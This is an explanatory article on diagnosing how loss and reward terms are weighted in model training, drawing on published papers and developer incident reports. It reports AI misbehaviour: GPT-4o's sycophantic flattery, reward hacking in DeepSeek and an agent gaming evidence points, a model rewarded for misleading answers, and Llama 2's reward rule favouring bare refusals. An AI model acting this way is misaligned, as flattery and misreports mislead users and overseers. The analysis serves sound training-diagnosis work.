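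The policy-gradient share may also be inflated, because computing a gradient from a few sampled outputs adds noise, which increases its length. To estimate the underlying length, a developer can compute the gradient on two independent batches and take the dot product. The noise in the two batches is unrelated, so the dot product averaged over many pairs approximates the squared length of the underlying gradient. If that average is 0.01, the underlying length is 0.1 instead of 0.5. The policy-gradient share then falls to 13 per cent, and the contrastive term becomes the largest at 53 per cent.

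Adam also changes each term's share of the update, because it divides each parameter's step by √v, the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients. Suppose the contrastive gradient falls mainly on parameters whose √v is ten times as large as elsewhere. Its share then drops from 35 per cent to roughly 5. Developers who use Adam should therefore divide each term's gradient by √v, parameter by parameter, before measuring its length.

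Honesty is the first term to investigate because its share is 4 per cent. If the held-out honesty loss is falling and the model's reports prove true on an independent test, nothing needs to change. If not, the developer can raise the honesty weight from 1 to 4, which brings its share to 15 per cent. It is best to keep the other loss weights fixed and continue training two copies from the same checkpoint, one with the new honesty weight and one with the old. After a few hundred steps, the developer can compare the copies on honesty loss, accepted solutions and the truth of their reports. If correctness falls as honesty improves, there is a trade-off, and the developer must decide how much correctness to give up. If honesty doesn't improve, the angles between the gradients may explain why.

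### Gradient histograms in physics-informed networks

The best-known case of diagnosis by gradient size involves physics-informed neural networks, which learn the solution of a differential equation from two losses. One loss measures how far the network's output violates the equation inside a region, and the other measures how far the output is from the known values on the boundary. Without the boundary values, the equation can have infinitely many solutions.

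Wang, Teng and Perdikaris (2020), in *Understanding and mitigating gradient pathologies in Physics-informed neural networks*, trained a physics-informed network on the Helmholtz equation, which describes waves, with equal weights on the equation and boundary losses. After 40,000 steps, the network fitted the boundary badly. The paper gives its relative error as 15.7 per cent in one place and 18.1 per cent in another. The researchers plotted histograms of the gradients from each loss for every layer. The boundary gradients clustered tightly around zero, while the equation gradients spread much more widely.

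The imbalance was traced to the equation loss, which contains second derivatives of the network's output. For a solution of the form sin(Cx), the upper bound on the gradient of this loss grows with C⁴, so doubling the number of waves raises the bound 16-fold. The bound on the gradient of the boundary loss does not grow with C.

Wang and colleagues set the boundary weight to the largest entry of the equation gradient divided by the average size of the entries in the boundary gradient, and smoothed this ratio over time. This reduced the error to 1.3 per cent with the same network. Because the exact solution was known, the experiment links the boundary term's small share of the gradient to actual error in the solution. The boundary fit was bad, and a larger weight repaired it. The weight settled during training, so a well-chosen fixed weight might have done as well, but Wang and colleagues dismissed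 manual tuning as impractical.

Gradient size also doesn't measure curvature, which is how quickly a gradient changes as the parameters move. In the same problem, the equation loss curved so sharply in some directions that it oscillated strongly while the boundary loss fell. When one term has sharp curvature, the developer has to lower the learning rate for all of them.

### The angle between gradients

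Gradient conflict can explain why a term's loss doesn't improve when its weight is raised. Suppose that in the four-term example the honesty gradient has a cosine of −0.5 with the policy-gradient term's gradient and is at right angles to the other two. In one step, honesty's own gradient at a weight of 1 lowers the honesty loss by 0.0025η, while the policy-gradient term raises it by 0.0125η. The honesty loss therefore rises at any weight below 5. Raising the weight to 4, as suggested above, would slow the rise but not reverse it.

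At a given point in training, weights change the lengths of the weighted gradients but not the angles between them. In line with this, Yang and colleagues found no consistent relation between the average cosine of these angles and the quality of their 19 sets of fixed weights. They had more success with 2ab/(a² + b²), which measures how similar two weighted lengths a and b are and is 1 when they are equal. In the example, it is 0.98 for the contrastive and policy-gradient terms and 0.20 for the honesty and policy-gradient terms.

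An average cosine can also hide short conflicts. During the image-generation runs in *APEX*, severe conflicts between rewards came in bursts, so a developer who measured angles only occasionally could have missed them.

*APEX* suggests another sign of conflict, which requires no gradients. The paper standardises each of four rewards, adds them with weights that sum to 1, and tracks the variance of the result. The variance fell from about 0.40 to 0.28, and the paper concludes that the rewards had begun to oppose one another. But four uncorrelated rewards with equal weights would give a variance of 0.25. Unless the weights were quite uneven, a value of 0.28 suggests that the rewards had become nearly uncorrelated, not opposed.

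### Why a gradient share does not settle the matter

At a minimum of a weighted sum of two losses, the weighted gradients cancel, so they have equal magnitude even if one loss is much larger than the other. On the convex front L₁ = θ², L₂ = (1 − θ)², weights of 0.1 and 0.9 lead to θ = 0.9, where L₁ is 0.81 and L₂ is 0.01. The weighted gradient magnitudes are 0.1 × 1.8 and 0.9 × 0.2, which are both 0.18. A developer who measured each term's share of the gradient at the end of the run would therefore find equal shares, although L₁ is 81 times L₂.

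A large gradient does not always mean fast learning. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train three language models with 3 or 7 billion parameters on mixtures of tasks, sampling each task equally often. For Qwen2.5-7B on one mixture, the squared length of the programming gradient was up to 15 times that of the mathematics gradient. Yet programming was among the tasks whose average reward rose least from shortly before a given step to shortly after it.

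In another mixture, simple arithmetic had squared gradients up to 33 times as large as those of harder mathematics problems, which makes the gradients themselves up to 5.7 times as long. Most of the improvement on arithmetic came early, and the 7-billion-parameter model ended with 99.2 per cent of arithmetic test questions right. The arithmetic gradient remained larger than the others, even though a solved term should have little gradient and the gradients within each task did shrink as rewards rose. Sampling noise may account for part of this.

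Wu and colleagues also tried drawing tasks with larger gradients more often, while giving every task at least 10 per cent of the samples. Average accuracy fell in five of six comparisons, by 0.4 to 3.7 percentage points, and rose by 0.9 points in the sixth, which suggests that large gradients did not mark the tasks with the most to gain. In a similar test in *APEX*, weights that depended only on gradient size led to sudden jumps in KL divergence.

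These results are evidence against using gradient size to decide where to train more. They don't show that equalising gradients would help, a question Wu and colleagues leave to future work. A term's gradient is easier to interpret when compared with its own earlier values than with another term's gradient. If the honesty gradient has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.05 while the honesty loss fell close to zero, the 4 per cent share is a sign of success. If the gradient has been 0.05 from the start and the loss has not moved, the small share is more likely a sign of neglect.

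### Runs with changed weights

A developer can test a term's effect directly by changing its weight and training again. In a removal test, the developer sets one weight to zero and observes what happens to everything else. OpenAI ran such a test when it compared InstructGPT with and without its pretraining term, and found the loss of truthfulness in the smallest model. Halving or doubling a weight instead keeps the model closer to the one the developer intends to use.

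| Result | Likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the contrastive term improves honesty and leaves correctness unchanged | The contrastive term crowds out honesty | Lower the contrastive weight |
| Removing a term changes nothing | The term is solved, duplicates another term or has almost no gradient | Inspect its loss, then remove the suspected duplicate as well |
| Doubling the honesty weight improves honesty at little cost | The weight was too low | Double it again until a cost appears |
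| Doubling the honesty weight changes nothing | Honesty is near its limit, or the loss gives no usable signal | Train on honesty alone |

Removing a term to measure its influence can mislead when two terms have the same effect, because either can produce it without the other. Removing a term also strengthens the others under Adam or GRPO, because both rescale the remaining signal. If honesty improves after the contrastive term is removed, part of the improvement may therefore be due to larger updates from the honesty term.

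Doubling a weight also tests whether a run has converged. Suppose one model trains on correctness and honesty losses with equal weights, a second trains with the honesty weight doubled, and each reaches the minimum of its own weighted sum. The correctness loss must then rise by at least as much as the honesty loss falls, and by at most twice as much. If it rose by less than the honesty loss fell, the second model would have a lower sum under the original weights than the first, so the first could not have reached the minimum. For example, if the honesty loss falls by 0.25 nats per token and the correctness loss rises by only 0.02, the original run had not finished or had settled in a poor local minimum. The rule applies to training losses, not to scores on new data.

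Training on a single term shows how much that term can improve when no others compete with it. *APEX* used such runs for two of its rewards. Training only on legible text raised accuracy from 0.59 to 0.92, and training only on human preference raised the preference score from 21.72 to 23.53. With four equally weighted rewards, the model achieved 88 per cent of the gain from training on that reward alone for text, but only 50 per cent for preference. For aesthetics, it achieved only 23 per cent of the possible gain, taking the preference-only model's aesthetic score as the limit. Percentages allow these gains to be compared even though the rewards are measured in different units.

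The best values from separate runs may not be achievable together. The text-only model's aesthetic score fell below that of the untrained model. Guessing a limit without a run is also risky. *APEX* assumed a limit of about 4.3 out of 5 for image quality, but its final model scored 4.42.

All these comparisons need repeats with other random seeds. If honesty scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, and each setting has three runs, a difference of up to about 5 points between two settings could easily be due to chance. Repeats can also reveal a concave front, because runs with identical weights then end in two separate clusters. They don't measure the variation from other choices, such as the learning rate, which caused more variation than the seed in Xin and colleagues' simulation.

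### Measuring large models

For four terms, the full set of tests takes 17 runs: one baseline, four with a term removed, eight with one weight halved or doubled, and four that train on a single term. Using three seeds for each brings the total to 51. Few developers can afford this for a large model, but most tests can start from a shared checkpoint. If the 12 runs that remove a term or change a weight each last a tenth of the usual length, together they use as much compute as 1.2 full runs. Short runs miss slow effects, such as the decline in correctness that appeared after 400 steps in the GDPO experiments.

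Computing separate gradients at every step also takes a lot of time and memory. In Yang and colleagues' driving experiment, a step took 0.453 seconds with a plain weighted sum and 1.130 seconds with GradNorm, which needs a gradient for each task. One gradient of a model with 7 billion parameters fills 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

A diagnosis needs far fewer measurements than a training method does. If measuring every term triples the time for a step, doing so once every 100 steps adds 2 per cent to the run. Wang and colleagues suggest updating their gradient statistics every ten steps or so. *APEX* estimated each reward's gradient from one batch of eight per epoch, which added less than 10 per cent to training time. Because such estimates are noisy, it averaged them over time, giving each new estimate a weight of 20 per cent.

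Developers can also restrict the measurement to a few layers. Each gradient for a layer with 200 million parameters takes only 0.4 gigabytes. But terms can act on different parts of a network. For example, a contrastive loss on internal representations may have most of its gradient in layers the developer did not choose. Measuring the whole network once or twice shows whether the chosen layers are representative.

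Rewards can be used to approximate gradient length with even less compute. Wu and colleagues found that the average absolute advantage roughly follows gradient length within a task, so it can track one task over time. It can't reliably compare tasks, because the same advantage came with much smaller gradients in mathematics than in financial questions. In four tool-calling set-ups, He and colleagues compared their spread-based weights with a gradient-based method. The spread-based weights gave higher accuracy each time, by 0.1 to 0.8 points. Gaps this small may be chance, but the comparison provides no evidence that the gradient-based method's extra backward passes were worth the compute.

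### Tests outside the training objective

All the measurements so far depend on the training terms, so they can't show that a term is a poor measure of what the developer wants. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a way to check this during training. It used GRPO to train a legal-reasoning model on a proxy reward computed from surface features of the text, and logged the true reward for the same outputs with a weight of zero. If the proxy rises while the true reward falls, the developer knows the model is exploiting the proxy, whatever the gradient shares are.

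Ichihara and colleagues' translation results show why an outside test is needed to tell whether one term's domination does harm. The next table compares the Llama result with those of two other models. The last column shows how often GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training, preferred the GRPO-trained model's translation to the original model's.

| Model | Accuracy score, before and after | Readability score, before and after | Trained model's translation preferred |
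|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | 0.66, 0.62 | 0.70, 0.86 | 66.0% |
| Qwen | 0.67, 0.65 | 0.66, 0.74 | 53.0% |
| Llama | 0.65, 0.60 | 0.67, 0.90 | 35.6% |

Readability dominated in all three runs, and accuracy fell each time. Yet the judge preferred Sarashina's new translations, had almost no preference for or against Qwen's, and rejected most of Llama's. Someone looking only at the reward curves would have diagnosed all three runs the same way.

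For the four-term example, a comparable test would use new problems and record how the model found each answer, so that a person or program could check the model's reports against that record. The test stays independent only while it doesn't influence training. A developer who adjusts the loss weights until the test score improves has in effect added that score to the objective, and needs a new test for the final model.

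## Reports from deployed models

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI believes that the update's changes, including a new reward, together weakened the reward that had kept sycophancy in check. If so, a problem familiar from small experiments also occurred in a product with 500 million weekly users.

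### The GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff usually test many small changes separately and then combine them into one updated model. The model learns first from examples of ideal answers, then through reinforcement learning with rewards based on correctness, helpfulness, safety, compliance with OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answers.

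The April update combined changes to the use of feedback, ChatGPT's memory of its users and the freshness of its data, among others. It added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The next table separates what OpenAI states about the update from what it only believes.

| Claim | How OpenAI presents it |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | Fact |
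| Each change had looked beneficial on its own | Fact |
| Each change may have contributed to sycophancy when combined with the others | "Early assessment" |
| Together, the changes weakened the influence of the primary reward | Belief |
| User ratings amplified the shift, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers | Likely |
| Memory can make sycophancy worse | Seen in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

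Adding a reward weakens the influence of the existing ones even if their coefficients stay the same. If a second reward has the same weight and spread as the primary reward and is independent of it, the primary reward's correlation with the total falls from 1 to 0.71. It falls to 0.50 if the two rewards have a correlation of −0.5, for example because users often prefer answers that score low on the primary reward.

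Changes that look harmless separately can also have a large effect together. In an invented example, a frank answer gets a weighted reward 0.30 higher than a flattering one, the reference model gives the two equal probability, and β is 0.1. The best policy then gives the flattering answer 5 per cent of the time. If each of three changes shifts the difference by 0.12 towards flattery, any one alone raises the share of flattering answers to 14 per cent, and all three together raise it to 65 per cent. Someone who tested the changes separately and added up their effects would have expected 33 per cent.

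OpenAI's explanation is therefore plausible, but the published evidence doesn't establish it. OpenAI gave no weights, did not say what the primary reward measured, and published no run with the new reward removed. The rollback restored an earlier model and so undid all the changes at once.

An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. It also described thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a normal part of how OpenAI teaches its models, so the ratings may not have been new, and outsiders can't tell how much their influence grew. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) claims that OpenAI put heavier weights on user satisfaction. This goes further than OpenAI's own account, which describes an added reward and a weakened primary one.

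### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's standard tests included mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on release tracked sycophancy, although its researchers had discussed the risk for some time. A small number of users also tried the new model in an A/B test, which compares two versions in normal use, and seemed to like it.

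The A/B test was not an independent check on the new reward because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data the reward used. A model that had learned to earn good ratings by agreeing with users would tend to do well on this test.

Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI followed the favourable test results over these impressions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

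The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model's behaviour fell short of its expectations. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block releases over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good. This would help with sycophancy, but a test for one known fault may miss others. The case is good evidence that a serious change in behaviour can pass a large developer's usual tests, but much weaker evidence about what caused that change.

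### A verbal habit traced to one reward

A year later, OpenAI published a more detailed investigation of a less serious fault. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. No test score fell sharply and no training measurement jumped. OpenAI included the words in a check of verbal habits because a safety researcher had noticed them.

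The habit was concentrated in the optional "Nerdy" personality. Nerdy responses made up 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7 per cent of the goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as elsewhere. The personality's instructions to use playful language explained part of the difference.

OpenAI looked for another cause by comparing reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that did not. The reward for the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. This does not prove that the words caused the higher scores, since playful answers may both score higher and mention goblins more often. But the distinction hardly matters for training, because reinforcement learning makes every feature of a high-scoring output more probable.

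The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions, although from a lower level. OpenAI concludes that the habit spread from the Nerdy setting. It also says the habit can persist when developers reuse a model's outputs as examples for supervised training, because the next model learns the habit from them. A search of the supervised data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and further checks found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

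A reward can continue to affect later models after its weight is set to zero. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned the creatures less often. GPT-5.5 never had the setting, but it mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had started before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI gave its coding tool, Codex, an instruction not to mention them.

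The evidence for a cause is stronger here than in the GPT-4o case because OpenAI measured what one reward favoured and tracked the habit during training. However, it did not publish the reward's weight or how strongly the reward favoured creature words. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data for later training, so if a later model stopped mentioning goblins, it would be unclear which of the two steps had worked.

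### Llama 2: switching between two scores

Other developers have published their rules for combining rewards in more detail. Meta trained its Llama 2 chat models with two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because a single model can struggle to judge both. In the PPO stage of training, *Llama 2* (2023) does not add the two scores. Each answer receives only one of them:

- the safety score, if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to elicit an unsafe answer, or if the safety score is below 0.15
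- the helpfulness score in all other cases

The next table applies this rule to four invented answers.

| Answer | Safety score | Helpfulness score | Reward on an ordinary prompt | Reward on a tagged prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful, just below the threshold | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Useful, just above the threshold | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| Safe and fairly useful | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
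| Bare refusal | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.99 |

On an ordinary prompt, the first two answers differ very little in safety, and the second earns the highest reward. On a tagged prompt, helpfulness doesn't affect the reward, so the bare refusal scores highest. The rule resembles a gate, except that a gate would still reward helpfulness on tagged prompts once an answer was safe enough.

Meta chose the threshold of 0.15 to filter out unsafe answers. On its safety test set, 89 per cent of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55 per cent of the unsafe answers. If these figures hold for untagged prompts, 45 per cent of the unsafe answers to those prompts would receive the helpfulness score. The tags reduce this problem if they cover most of the prompts that lead to unsafe answers.

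After choosing a score s, Meta converts it to log[s/(1 − s)], which spreads out values near 0 and 1, and then standardises the results. Meta found these steps important for keeping training stable and balancing the score properly against the KL penalty. It set the penalty's weight, β, to 0.01 for the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and 0.005 for those with 34 and 70 billion. The switching rule removes the weights between helpfulness and safety, but the developer still has to choose β, the threshold and which prompts to tag.

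### DeepSeek-R1: a reward for staying in one language

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, did add its rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that learned from an accuracy reward and a format reward with equal weights. This model often mixed languages, especially English and Chinese, in the reasoning that it wrote before an answer. For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company therefore added a third reward:

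language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

DeepSeek added this fraction directly to the total, which amounts to a weight of 1. It says it used the reward because people find the text easier to read, but it doesn't explain why it chose that weight.

As with other rewards that GRPO adds together, the effect of this weight depends on how much each reward varies. Suppose every answer has the correct format and the language fraction has a standard deviation of 0.03 and varies independently of accuracy. If half the answers to a problem are right, the language reward's correlation with the total is only 0.06. If all are right, the language reward determines the whole advantage. It can therefore shape the wording of answers to problems the model has already mastered, while having little effect on answers to harder ones.

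DeepSeek tested the reward by training a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Language consistency remained stable with the reward, whereas the model increasingly mixed languages during training without it. The reward left mathematics results about the same but made coding results slightly worse, which DeepSeek accepted for the sake of readability. This is better evidence than OpenAI published about GPT-4o because the two runs isolate the effect of one reward, although the effect on coding and mathematics could differ in the full 671-billion-parameter model.

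In the second stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek also used learned reward models for general questions. Each general prompt belonged to either a helpfulness or a safety dataset, and its answers received only the corresponding score. This avoids directly trading one score against the other on the same answer, but unlike Meta's rule, it sets no safety threshold for answers to helpfulness prompts.

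DeepSeek also limited how long it used the learned rewards. The second stage used general prompts and preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps. The company had observed that longer training on the helpfulness reward could lead to reward hacking, in which a model exploits errors in a reward. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a set of programming contest problems, fell. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek used rules and test cases instead of learned rewards.

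The published KL coefficient of 0.001 is also hard to interpret without knowing that DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training every 400 steps. This happened about 25 times over the 10,400 steps of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training. The penalty therefore slowed the model's drift between replacements but did not keep the final model close to the original one.

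### Two recipes from 2026

Recipes can now contain dozens of terms. The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that transcribes documents, lists 34 scores and penalties, each between 0 and 1 and each with its own weight. The developers add these within 16 groups, which they call panels, and then combine the panels with weights that add up to 1, so every new panel reduces the share of the others. If the panels were equally weighted, a seventeenth would reduce each one's share from 6.25 to 5.9 per cent. A developer could overlook this dilution when adding one more reward to an ordinary sum.

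The recipe combines a weighted sum with a gate, a multiplier that reduces or removes seven content scores when the output repeats itself or is much longer or shorter than the reference text. Outputs that are too long also get a separate penalty, so the same error counts twice. For short outputs, the developers use only the gate, because they found that a penalty can give an empty page a higher reward than a half-finished one. In a plain sum, this can happen only if the penalty is smaller for the empty page than for the half-finished one. They also add 250 characters to both lengths before comparing them, so that a difference of a few words on a short page does not trigger the gate.

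*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning, describes a simpler recipe for an AI agent. Correctness has a weight of 1, and four other terms score the agent's behaviour, such as whether it bases its answer on evidence and avoids unnecessary cost and repetition. Training on this sum produced better behaviour than training on correctness alone, but the agent could earn the points for evidence even when its answer was wrong. If the behavioural terms are worth 0.4 in total, for example, perfecting them earns as much as raising the success rate by 40 percentage points. *What Broke & Why* also reports that good-looking behaviour is often easier to learn than correct answers, which agrees with the experiments on length and correctness. It covers a training project, so it doesn't show that the problem reached users.

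### What developers choose to publish

All these accounts come from the developers, who decide which failures to disclose and in how much detail. OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* in September 2026 with six incident reports, but the framework's rules are voluntary. Georgetown Law's brief noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only general summaries of its remedies for sycophancy and had not arranged for anyone outside the company to verify them.

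The six incidents also differ in how clearly a reward explains the behaviour. In one, OpenAI judged that misleading answers had earned higher rewards during GPT-5.6 Sol's training, according to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol'un hatalarını gizlemek için talimatlar yazdığını açıkladı*. In another, an unreleased model wrote itself instructions unrelated to its task, and OpenAI found no obvious reward advantage to explain them, according to *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* from the Romanian agency Mediafax. Strange behaviour after training on many rewards is therefore not by itself evidence that one reward was weighted too heavily.

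According to Mediafax, OpenAI also cautions that the reports describe individual cases and do not measure how often such behaviour occurs. A developer that publishes many incidents may have worse models, or it may monitor them more closely. Published cases probably also over-represent faults that people can see. Users could recognise flattery and goblins by reading a few answers, but false accounts of how a model solved a problem are much harder to notice.
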